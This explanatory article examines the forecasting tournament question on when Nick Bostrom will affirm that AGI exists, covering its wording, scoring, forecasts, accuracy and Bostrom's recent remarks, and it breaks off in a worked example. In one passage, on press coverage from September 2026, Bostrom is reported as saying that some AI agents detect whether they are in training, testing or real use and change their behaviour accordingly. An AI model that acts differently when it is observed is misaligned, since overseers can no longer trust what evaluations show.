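# The forecasting tournament question on when Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists

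## What did the tournament ask about Nick Bostrom, and why make one person the judge?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict future events, asked forecasters how likely it was that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. AGI means, roughly, AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. This was Question 51 of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a four-month exercise on threats to humanity's survival. The question's outcome depends on a statement by Bostrom, whereas forecasting questions about AI often depend on a test score or some other measurement.

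### The tournament

The XPT ran from June through October 2022. Its participants were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in Good Judgment Project tournaments. That project grew out of the work of the social scientist Philip Tetlock. According to *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (Henshall, 2024), Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts between 1984 and 2003 and found that they often did no better than chance. His team later dominated a forecasting competition that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2010, and named its own most accurate members superforecasters. Superforecasters have been reasonably accurate up to about two years ahead. It is unknown whether they are also accurate over 8, 28 or 78 years, the horizons in Question 51.

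The tournament had 169 participants, but FRI's posts differ on how many were superforecasters and how many were experts. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Bridget Williams, in another FRI post, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Presumably one of them swapped the figures. The discrepancy matters little for the Bostrom question, which at most 32 superforecasters and 15 experts answered, with five of those experts specializing in AI.

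The experts were not a random sample of their fields. According to the tournament report, as quoted in a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. People in that movement take risks from AI seriously and know Bostrom's work well, so many of the experts were probably fairly familiar with the man whose judgment they were predicting. Another commenter says that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

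Participants went through four stages, beginning with their own forecasts and then refining them in discussion with a team. Each team wrote a "rationale" summarizing the main arguments its members had made for their different forecasts. A rationale is therefore a record of the discussion, often including disagreements, rather than a joint verdict. The discussion could be sparse. One participant who commented on the announcement remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waits of more than a week for feedback. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complex topics.

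FRI wanted to learn whether the two groups could persuade each other, and whether people who do well on short-range questions hold distinctive views about the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. Forecasters made their last updates on 31 October 2022, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

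### The wording, and what it leaves open

FRI labels the question "Nick Bostrom Affirms Existence of AGI". *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a later FRI review of the tournament, says the 2030 version asked whether Bostrom "affirms the existence of AGI by 2030". Henshall uses nearly the same words but presents it as a question about when this would happen, although forecasters did not name a year.

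These are short forms. The full wording, with its resolution criterion (the rule that decides afterwards how a question came out), belongs to the question appendix of the tournament report, and the published summaries do not reproduce it. Several things that matter for the probability are missing from them:

- What counts as affirming. A paper by Bostrom arguing that AGI exists would surely do. A half-serious "yes, arguably" in an interview might not, and the summaries give no rule for a statement hedged with "on some definitions".
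- Whether someone will ask him. If FRI writes to Bostrom in 2030 and he replies, the question comes close to "does Bostrom believe that AGI exists?" If he has to volunteer the statement, AGI could exist for years, and he could believe that it does, without any sentence of his that settles the matter.
- Whose definition of AGI applies. FRI may have supplied one for him to use, or may have left the term to him.
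- Whether "by 2030" means before that year begins or before it ends.
- Who decides if he is dead, silent or unable to answer.

The team rationales that Hadshar quotes give some hints about how forecasters read the question. One team listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" alongside building AGI among the things that might prove impossible, so it saw convincing him as a separate hurdle. Another wrote of the question resolving "with a 'yes' somewhere this century", which suggests that a single affirmation at any time before the deadline would be enough.

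The hardest gap to ignore is what happens to the question if Bostrom dies. He was born in March 1973, so he will be 57 at the end of 2030 and 77 at the end of 2050. At the end of 2100 he would be 127, five years older than the longest human life on reliable record. He would not need to live that long for a "yes", since an affirmation in 2055 would presumably count for 2100 as well. But the superforecasters' median rises from about 21% for 2050 to about 75% for 2100, and on a literal reading nearly all of that increase has to come from years in which Bostrom is over 77. At present mortality rates, a man of that age can expect to live around ten more years. The forecasters may have assumed a substitute judge, considered what Bostrom would say if he were alive, expected advanced AI to lengthen his life, or not thought much about his death. Which of these they did is unclear from the summaries.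 The missing rule is a minor problem for 2030 and a modest one for 2050, but it makes the 2100 figure hard to interpret.

### Bostrom's standing in 2022

Bostrom was a reasonable choice if the judge had to be one person. His *CV* lists a first degree from Gothenburg in philosophy, mathematics, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence, a master's thesis in computational neuroscience at King's College London, and a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Henshall calls "seminal", argued that machines far more capable than people could threaten humanity's survival.

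He had also worked on the question of timing. He and the philosopher Vincent Müller polled AI experts about the field's future, and their paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes general AI from superintelligence, two ideas that people often confuse. General AI comes first and might lead to superintelligence, which Bostrom tentatively defines as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A judge who makes this distinction is less likely to wait until machines far surpass people before calling them AGI. This is only partly useful for Question 51, because Bostrom's best-known definition is of superintelligence and does not specify how broad or reliable a system must be before he will call it general.

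Bostrom did not run a company that builds AI, either. The heads of those companies were the obvious alternative judges, but they have a commercial interest in announcing that AGI has arrived.

### Why a person and not a test

FRI's summaries give no reason for choosing Bostrom, or for having a person decide at all. Other questions in the same tournament illustrate the general difficulty, though.

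A forecasting question needs an outcome that people can agree on afterwards, and AGI has no agreed test. One way round this is to write a test in advance. FRI did so in Question 44, on the date of "advanced AI", which required a single system that could do four things:

1. reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a human by conversing with it;
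2. answer questions with high competency across diverse fields;
3. do the same on interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises;
4. learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

A list like this is much easier to check than one man's opinion, but it can still give the wrong answer in two ways. The question could resolve "yes" because a system satisfies every item, even if that system can't do most of what people do at work and doesn't deserve the name AGI. The question could also stay unresolved after a more capable system exists, as some XPT teams recognized. One team pointed out that probably nobody would set out to build a system with exactly these four abilities, so even after a superior system arrived, showing that it could win at *Montezuma's Revenge* might not be anyone's priority. Another noted that if researchers moved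 on to a different game, the question might never resolve.

Fixed tests did become outdated quickly. FRI's later review found that language models had beaten the forecasters' expectations on three standard benchmarks from the tournament, and that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. These outcomes were clear enough to score, but a gold medal in mathematics does not show that a system is general. People also disagree when they judge a whole system instead of a score. Henshall contrasts Microsoft researchers, who saw "sparks of AGI" in the language model GPT-4, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had earlier compared such claims to treating the first monkey to climb a tree as progress towards a moon landing.

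FRI did not keep to one definition either. In an unpaid questionnaire after the tournament, it defined AGI economically, as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the world to a comparable degree. A chatbot that easily satisfies Question 44 could fall well short of that definition.

Letting a person decide removes the need to foresee all this. Bostrom can look at the systems that exist in 2030, weigh abilities that nobody thought to list in 2022, and disregard a high score if the system earned it by some narrow trick. The question can leave the definition vague because a competent judge will fill it in later. However, forecasters now have to predict how the judge will decide as well as how the technology will develop.

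Other question writers have also relied on human judgment, but with more than one judge. The *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of possible forecasting questions, assigns some of its harder questions to a "resolution council". One question is how much less computing power will be needed at later dates to match the best April 2023 results on a large set of machine-learning benchmarks. Measuring this exactly would be laborious, so the question resolves to the council's best estimate. A council can also continue after any one member dies, which matters for a deadline in 2100.

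### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check yet

The XPT offered money for good forecasts, but the distant dates also meant that FRI could not wait until 2100 to find out who deserved a bonus. In their March 2022 proposal, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had argued that where ordinary scoring is impossible, forecasters should be tested on how well they predict each other's judgments. The XPT used this method, called reciprocal scoring, for what Hadshar calls "long-run questions".

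Under this method, a forecaster gives her own probability for the event and also predicts the median answer of another group of forecasters whom the organisers have reason to think accurate. Within weeks, the organisers can collect that group's answers and reward her according to how close her prediction came to the median.

In an invented example, five people in the reference group put the chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 at 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 95%, so the median is 70%. Ana thinks the chance is only 30% but expects the group's median to be 65%. Ben thinks it is 75% and expects the group's median to be 90%. The penalty in this example is the squared distance from the right answer, a common rule in forecasting, so the best possible score is zero.

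| | Own probability | Prediction of the group's median | Reciprocal penalty | Ordinary penalty if Bostrom affirms AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 30% | 65% | (0.65 − 0.70)² = 0.0025 | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| Ben | 75% | 90% | (0.90 − 0.70)² = 0.04 | (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 |

Ana gets the better reciprocal score, which doesn't depend on anything Bostrom says. If Bostrom announces in 2060 that AGI exists, Ben will have made the better forecast of the event, but the money will have been paid out long before then.

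Reciprocal scoring rests on the hope that a careful group trying to be accurate will land near the truth, so that predicting the group's forecast takes much the same thinking as predicting the event. There is some support for this, as people who do well under reciprocal scoring also tend to do well on short-range questions, but whether the link holds over decades is unclear. The method has a particular weakness for Question 51. If most of the reference group overlooks the possibility of Bostrom's death, a forecaster who remembers it earns more by predicting their oversight than by correcting for it. FRI intended to address this by encouraging forecasters to persuade the group, with bonuses meant for participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted the others accurately.

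FRI's summaries do not state which of the three dates used reciprocal scoring. The announcement describes 2030 as "medium-run" and 2050 as "longer-run", so reciprocal scoring very likely covered 2050 and 2100, but it may or may not have covered 2030. FRI's review places Question 51 in the next wave of questions to resolve. The 2030 forecasts will then be checked against what Bostrom has said, and someone will have to decide whether any of it amounts to an affirmation.

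## What did superforecasters and experts answer, and why?

Superforecasters thought it very unlikely that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030 and fairly likely that he would by 2100. Experts gave higher probabilities for every date. The medians below come from Hadshar.

| Group | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median passes 50% (interpolated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
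| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1.0% | 20.5% | 74.8% | about 2077 |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3.0% | 45.5% | 85.0% | about 2056 |
| Domain experts | 5 | 9.0% | 46.0% | 87.0% | about 2055 |

The years in the last column are calculated from the other figures, not given by forecasters, and assume that each median rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' median rises from 20.5% to 74.8% over those 50 years, so it would reach 50% after about 27 years, around 2077. If the probability rose faster at first, it would pass 50% earlier.

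The superforecasters and domain experts disagree more about when Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists than about whether he will. The experts' median probability is nine times the superforecasters' for 2030, a little over twice as high for 2050, and about 1.2 times as high for 2100. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, differed from the superforecasters in much the same way. In January 2023 it gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Its definition required a system to pass a demanding Turing test but did not require anyone to affirm that AGI exists, so some of the gap for 2030 may come from the wording.

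The domain experts' row needs the most caution because it covers only five people. Their median is the middle person's answer, and one more participant could have changed it a lot.

Over the tournament, the standard deviation of the answers (a measure of their spread) fell by 42% among superforecasters and rose by 207%, roughly tripling, among domain experts. There were only five domain experts, so a single revision could have caused the increase. For example, if their answers were 36%, 41%, 46%, 51% and 56%, and the highest moved to 95%, the standard deviation would rise from about 8 points to about 24, while the median would stay at 46%. The superforecasters seem to have converged on each other rather than on the experts, since Karger and colleagues found that neither group moved the other much. The superforecasters' agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because people who discuss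 a question together can come to share a mistake.

According to a reader who cites the question's pages in the full tournament report, five experts on Bostrom's work vote in his place if he is unavailable, a rule that the short summaries omit. If this is right, a forecaster could give 75% for 2100 without expecting Bostrom to live to 127. The same reader says that the question leaves the meaning of AGI to Bostrom.

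### The arguments inside the teams

Forecasters disagreed about whether the kind of progress AI was making leads to AGI, but none seems to have disputed that AI was improving. One team listed advances in vision, speech, language, planning and robotics over the previous five years, and wrote that text and image models were doing better "than most had imagined at this stage". Another team reported that none of its members doubted that machine learning would keep developing.

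Some forecasters thought that larger models, with more data and computing power, might be enough to produce AGI. One team thought scaling would probably fail to overcome some obstacles, but still saw a fair chance that it would work. It added that the question could resolve "yes" this century without researchers overcoming every obstacle. This is a decent argument for a high probability by 2100, but it gives little support for a high probability by 2030.

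Others expected that AGI would need new breakthroughs in computing and other fields. They also pointed to a shortage of training data. One team argued that most human behaviour has never been digitized, so a model would have nothing to learn from for most problems. Another observed that systems at the time did well only where large, reliable data sets existed. Later successes in mathematics don't fully answer this objection, which concerns the breadth of a model's abilities, because mathematics has an unusually large supply of written problems and solutions.

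Teams also looked at what other people had predicted. Two names came up in particular:

- Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, had estimated when it would become affordable to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her "biological anchors" report based the computing requirement on comparisons with biology. In 2022 she moved her median date from 2050 to 2040.
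- Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, gave more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and 67% by 2100. One team called these "very thoughtful numbers" because he had drawn on several methods.

Karnofsky used Cotra's report as one of his methods, so their opinions are not independent. Another of his methods, based on general assumptions about how often ambitious research projects succeed, gave only a 20% chance by 2100.

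The same team cited a survey of AI researchers whose median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2059. The 2016 survey had given 2061, so the expected date had moved only two years earlier. The team said that the timeline had shortened by about eight years since 2016, but six of those years had passed between the surveys. The team's better example was Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, where the predicted date for AGI had moved 15 years earlier within a few months.

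The most common reason for distrusting such dates was that earlier predictions had failed. One team mentioned the inventor Ray Kurzweil's bold predictions. Another argued that predictions are usually too optimistic, in support of forecasts close to 0% for 2030, 15–40% for 2050 and around 70% for 2100. These forecasts almost exactly match the superforecasters' medians, so this reasoning may best represent the group. A superforecaster who took part recalled that many colleagues suspected the recent advances were the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Past failures are a good reason to discount confident dates, but a weaker reason to discount what the systems of 2022 could already do.

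Several arguments had less to do with AI research. War might halt progress or speed it up by starting an arms race, and a global catastrophe might end it. One team drew on Bostrom's own argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. The team suggested that if an AI runs the simulation, it might want to stop us from building full AI. The published excerpt includes no probability for this.

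Only one of the Question 51 rationales that Hadshar quotes mentions Bostrom's judgment as a factor, listing "Nick Bostrom Convincing" as an obstacle. The others read like arguments about when AGI will exist. Many forecasters may have answered that simpler question and adjusted little or not at all for whether Bostrom would agree.

At the other extreme, one team recorded an argument for 55% by 2030 and 100% by both 2050 and 2100. The argument was that the most likely cause of a "no" by 2050 or later was a catastrophe unrelated to AI that set humanity back by years or decades. But a forecast of 100% implies no chance of such a catastrophe, or of Bostrom withholding his agreement. The 55% forecast implies that at least one person looking at the AI of 2022 thought an affirmation within about eight years was more likely than not.

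### Lower answers in the survey after the tournament

In a postmortem survey between November 2022 and February 2023, FRI asked participants directly for the probability of AGI by 2070. Their answers were surprisingly low. In the table below, the first column of figures is from the tournament and covers only people who also took the survey. The other columns are from the survey. "Growth" means that the world economy's output in some year is more than 15% above its previous peak. The number of respondents is in brackets.

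| Group | Bostrom affirms by 2050 | AGI by 2070 | Growth by 2070 | Growth by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 21% (26–31) | 13% (78) | 3.8% (78) | 3% (78) |
| All experts | 45.5% (12–14) | 25% (59) | 16% (58) | 10% (58) |
| Domain experts | 46% (5) | 20% (23) | 15% (23) | 5% (23) |

All three groups gave AGI a lower probability by 2070 than they gave Bostrom affirming it by 2050, even though the probability that something happens by a given date cannot fall as the date moves later. If Bostrom has a 21% chance of affirming AGI by 2050, he has at least a 21% chance of doing so by 2070.

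The survey used FRI's strict economic definition of AGI, which could explain this without anyone having made a mistake. Bostrom might well affirm that AGI exists after seeing a system that reasons as well as a person but costs too much to replace most workers or can't do physical work. A superforecaster whose forecasts matched both medians would have to give at least an 8% chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 but AI still falls short of the survey's standard in 2070. That seems plausible. A domain expert who matched both medians would have to give this at least a 26% chance, which is harder to believe because it is more than half of the 46% they gave to an affirmation.

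The survey and the tournament question also had different groups of respondents. Restricting the tournament figures to people who also took the survey barely changes them, but this doesn't show what the other survey respondents would have said about Bostrom. Only 26 to 31 of the 78 superforecasters in the survey had answered the question about him, and perhaps they were the ones who expected AGI soonest. This is possible because about 26% of the superforecasters in the survey, or some 20 people, gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, which is enough people to make up more than half of the group that answered Question 51. However, one participant recalls that the organizers assigned each person at least 15 questions, so people did not choose freely what to answer.

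The survey was also unpaid, and forecasters did not discuss it in teams. We can partly check whether this mattered, because FRI asked about growth by 2100 in both the tournament and the survey. The superforecasters' median was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey, so neither the lack of pay nor the larger group seems to have made much difference to them. The domain experts' median fell from 25% among five people to 5% among 23. With so few experts in the tournament sample, the likely explanation is a change of respondents. This check isn't decisive, because the people who answered the growth question may not be the ones who answered the Bostrom question, but it suggests that the definition matters more for superforecasters and the change of respondents matters more for experts.

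Timing probably doesn't help. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the survey was open, and that should have raised the estimates if it did anything.

Some answers were inconsistent. The survey defined transformative AI as growth above 15%, so the last two columns of the table describe the same event with different deadlines. Yet all three groups gave it a lower median by 2100 than by 2070. Differences in pay, definition or respondents can't explain this, because the same number of people in each group answered both questions in the same unpaid survey. But one question presented the event as a definition of transformative AI, and the other as a question about the economy. Perhaps respondents reacted to the label "transformative AI" and paid little attention to the number in the definition. Similarly, about 61% of experts agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, although only about 36% had given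 it a probability of 50% or more by 2070.

Participants' own accounts suggest that carelessness extended beyond the survey. One remembered people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future. Another believed that FRI had wrongly counted him as a superforecaster. A biology expert with little to add on the AI questions admitted to following everyone else's predictions. But a member of another team remembered several detailed, well-supported rationales.

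A few absurd answers hardly affect the median of 30 people's forecasts, so they probably don't explain the superforecasters' 1% for 2030. Copying is harder to spot, because an answer copied from the group looks reasonable but adds no information. The 1% may therefore rest on fewer independent judgments than the number of forecasters suggests.

### How their other AI forecasts turned out

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a report on 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. Four were about AI benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts), and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A summary from the institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

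| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off on all four. One unlikely outcome would prove little, since events with a 2.3% probability do happen. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed on all of them. In 2025 the AI systems that reached gold level at the olympiad all failed the sixth problem, typically the hardest, but *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several systems had a perfect score of 42 out of 42 in July 2026.

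The domain experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts did worse there. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps the experts tended to expect fast technological change in every field, which happened to be right for AI.

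Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that another group's median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points. This group had an easier task than the XPT participants, however. One of its benchmarks, FrontierMath, only appeared in November 2024, so the group was forecasting about a year ahead, while the XPT participants had to forecast the 2025 olympiad almost three years ahead.

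All this makes the 1% and 9% forecasts for Bostrom affirming AGI by 2030 look too low as judgments about technology, but it doesn't show by how much. An affirmation requires both a sufficiently capable system and Bostrom's public agreement that it is AGI. Benchmark results help in forecasting the system, but they provide almost no evidence about whether he would agree. Suppose a forecaster arrived at 1% by giving the system a 5% chance of existing in time, and Bostrom a 20% chance of affirming it if it did. Raising the 5% to 50% would bring the forecast to only 10%.

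FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions for 2025 and their views on long-term risks. That analysis concerned catastrophe and extinction, not the arrival of AGI, but it is a reason not to assume that whoever did best on those questions will also be right about 2100.

The 2030 outcome may not show much about which group forecast better. If Bostrom affirms AGI in time, that would count heavily in the domain experts' favour, because they gave that outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did. If he does not, that would be only very weak evidence that superforecasters understood AI better, because they gave that outcome a 99% probability and domain experts gave it 91%, a ratio of about 1.09.

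## Has Bostrom said anything that would settle the question?

By early December 2026, no public statement had turned up in which Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, though he may have made one that the press didn't notice. He has recently predicted AGI and superintelligence and discussed whether AI agents are self-aware, but he could say all of this while believing that AGI is still some way off. The 2030 question could still resolve as "yes" on any day, but it can't resolve as "no" until the deadline passes in three or four years, depending on what "by 2030" means.

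### What would persuade him

If Bostrom may decide what AGI means, his past definitions are the best guide to what he would accept. In their survey of AI experts, he and Müller asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This definition requires moderate skill across a wide range of work. If "professions" includes nursing and bricklaying, a system that reasons brilliantly would still not qualify without robots to control.

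Superintelligence requires far more skill. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom defined it as an intellect far better than the best human minds in "practically every field", from science to dealing with other people. He excluded the chess computer Deep Blue because it was good in only one field, and even there it was not vastly better than the best humans. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community. They achieve things that no individual could, but they do poorly in many fields, and their parts are too loosely connected to count as one intellect.

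Bostrom was writing about superintelligence, but breadth and integration seem just as relevant to whether a system is general. A large team of AI agents would be a difficult case for him. His definition allows an intellect to run on a network of computers, so whether a team counts as one intellect might depend on how closely its agents are integrated. The paper is only a rough guide, because it is 23 years old and Bostrom describes it on his website as "cursory notes; not very in-depth".

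A superintelligence would outperform the best humans in practically every field, so it would be general. If Bostrom announces that superintelligence exists, the question should therefore resolve "yes" even if he never uses the term AGI. This could matter because superintelligence is the subject he discusses most often.

### His statements in 2025 and 2026

Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, reports on an interview that Bostrom gave to the *London Standard*. "It's all happening now," he said of progress in AI, and the world seemed to be "on the track towards" AGI. This is a prediction, and if anything it suggests that in September 2025 he thought AGI did not yet exist. But the term AGI is outside the quotation marks, so it may not be Bostrom's, and the explanation that it means AI as intelligent as humans is Al-Sibai's. Bostrom may have been talking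 about superintelligence, which he mentions elsewhere in the interview as something we have yet to create.

He also listed four problems that advanced AI raises:

- how to align it with human values;
- how to govern it so that people don't misuse it;
- how to respect the moral status of digital minds;
- how to make sure that a superintelligence gets along with any others that exist, such as ones built by aliens.

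Bostrom can work on all four without deciding whether today's systems count as AGI. He therefore has little reason to raise the subject himself, and would probably affirm that AGI exists only if an interviewer asked him.

In an undated remark on his home page, Bostrom writes that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off". This is also a prediction, and it implies that superintelligence does not exist yet, but it leaves open whether AGI does. He may think that AGI, the earlier step, has already arrived, or he may expect both to arrive close together. The home page is a sensible place to look for an affirmation, since he recommends it as the most reliable way to get his news.

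The remarks that sound most like a "yes" appeared in the Indian press in mid-September 2026. NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware* (2026) attributes to Bostrom the view that AI agents have attained human-like consciousness "for all practical purposes". A fuller report in Telugu, Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ ఇప్పటికే మనుషుల్లా ఆలోచిస్తోంది* ("AI is already thinking like humans", 2026), has a headline that readers could easily mistake for an affirmation of AGI.

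Andhrajyothy goes on to attribute more modest claims to Bostrom. It reports him as saying that some agents behave in certain situations as if they were self-aware, and that some can tell whether they are in training, testing or real use and change their behaviour to suit. It also reports him as saying that they can reason about complicated moral questions, and that in discussions of moral philosophy they sometimes give better answers than many philosophers. NDTV may have meant much the same by "for all practical purposes", but saying that agents behave as if self-aware is a weaker claim than saying they have human-like consciousness. Andhrajyothy paraphrases Bostrom throughout and doesn't name the occasion, so his exact words remain uncertain.

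Andhrajyothy doesn't mention AGI, and NDTV's headline and summary are about consciousness, which is a different property. A mouse is probably conscious but can't do most of what people do, and a machine might do all of it without feeling anything. The remark about moral philosophy is more relevant because it concerns ability. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, so he now seems to think some agents have a little of the ability he once expected from superintelligence. But sometimes beating many philosophers in one field is much less than matching people in most fields.

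Bostrom and the physicist Brian Greene discussed whether AI creativity differs meaningfully from human creativity, and whether current models may already have some form of subjective experience, in the World Science Festival's *Artificial Utopia?*. Bostrom could accept that current models have subjective experience without affirming that AGI exists.

In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* reported his estimate that superintelligence could eventually raise average life expectancy to between 1,200 and 1,400 years, assuming it eliminates deaths from ageing. He stressed that the figure was hypothetical.

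This estimate bears on the problem of Bostrom's age in the 2100 forecasts. An average lifespan of 1,400 years corresponds to a constant risk of death of about 0.07% a year. If that were his risk from the end of 2050, he would have about a 96% chance of living to the end of 2100. But this does little to justify a high forecast for 2100, because AI that could stop ageing would very probably count as AGI already, and Bostrom could have affirmed it when it arrived.

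### How much the lack of an affirmation shows

Bostrom gave at least three other interviews in 2026: to the journalist Nicholas Thompson in May, to the podcaster Joe Rogan in July, and to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in November. No affirmation has turned up, but not everything he said in these interviews has been checked. Anyone resolving the question would need to check the full recordings, because the September headlines probably overstated his remarks, and a journalist could just as easily leave out a brief "yes, arguably".

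The absence of any report is still some evidence that Bostrom has not affirmed that AGI exists. Journalists wrote headlines about his views on self-aware agents and 1,400-year lifespans, and "Bostrom says AGI is here" would have been at least as good a story. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that he has affirmed it and thinks the press would have reported an affirmation 80% of the time. Finding no report should reduce the 20% to about 5%. If he would most likely affirm it in a passing remark on a long podcast, the chance of a report might be only 40%, and the probability would fall only to about 13%. These inputs are invented, but they show that the answer depends heavily on how noticeable an affirmation would be.

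Bostrom may think AGI does not exist, but he may also find the term too vague to be useful, or nobody may have asked him directly whether it exists.

### Two people who have said yes

The question could already have resolved if it had named Jensen Huang or Greg Brockman instead of Bostrom. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang and OpenAI* (2026) quotes statements both men made in September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Huang, CEO of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived." Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". He suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about now, and perhaps to Astra itself, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

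Huang's statement would settle a question about Huang on almost any reading. Brockman's is slightly less clear, because he predicts how people may look back and presents the rest as a personal view. But a question like this asks only for a personal view, so "I do think we're there" should be enough. The AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, but the judge could still answer "yes" if allowed to decide what AGI means.

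The AGI Society, which has a research conference and journal, then compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. Researchers haven't agreed on a test, so the comparison can't prove Huang and Brockman right or wrong, but it does show how uneven Astra's results are.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
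| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working through a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Exploring unfamiliar environments and working out the goal without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% |

Astra earned both ARC-AGI-3 scores, 62.7% with the standard software that connects a model to the test and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of the levels. But ARC Prize warns against treating even a near-perfect result as proof of AGI, because the benchmark measures progress towards systems that learn new skills efficiently.

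Other proposed tests measure quite different things. They include the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain through its design. For both, the AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models rather than from Astra. The AI critic Gary Marcus responded to Huang by pointing to ten tasks he had proposed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The two would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence that a system is general.

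The computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs that people do for a living, is probably the test on the AGI Society's list closest to Bostrom and Müller's definition. Astra's near-perfect mathematics score is little evidence of that ability. Its scores for operating a computer are more relevant, but they cover only one part of office work and no manual work.

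The AGI Society also cautions against crediting one model with another's achievements. Within days of the two executives' statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and that Astra formalized and verified it. Bostrom's 2003 argument about corporations suggests similar caution, since he did not think separate performers became a single intellect just because their combined achievements were extraordinary. By that standard, he could be as impressed as Huang by what AI companies have achieved and still want to see one system that can do most of it.

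## Is one person's word a good test of whether AGI exists?

Huang and Brockman have said that AGI exists and Bostrom apparently hasn't, although all three can look at the same systems. A forecast of what any of them will say is therefore partly about AI and partly about the speaker. People who cite the Bostrom forecasts usually care only about the AI part, so it helps to work out how each part affects the forecast.

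### Doubt about AGI and doubt about Bostrom

Bostrom could affirm AGI because it exists and he recognizes it, or because he mistakenly thinks it exists. For any deadline, the probability of an affirmation is the sum of these two possibilities:

P(he affirms AGI) = P(AGI exists) × P(he affirms it, given that it exists) + P(AGI does not exist) × P(he affirms it anyway)

The formula only makes sense if "AGI exists" has a fixed meaning, so a forecaster who uses it needs her own definition, which may differ from Bostrom's. The table gives invented numbers for two forecasters thinking about 2050.

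| | AGI exists | He affirms it if it exists | He affirms it if it doesn't | Forecast of an affirmation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carla | 20% | 95% | 2% | 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 20.6% |
| Dev | 70% | 28% | 4% | 0.70 × 0.28 + 0.30 × 0.04 = 20.8% |

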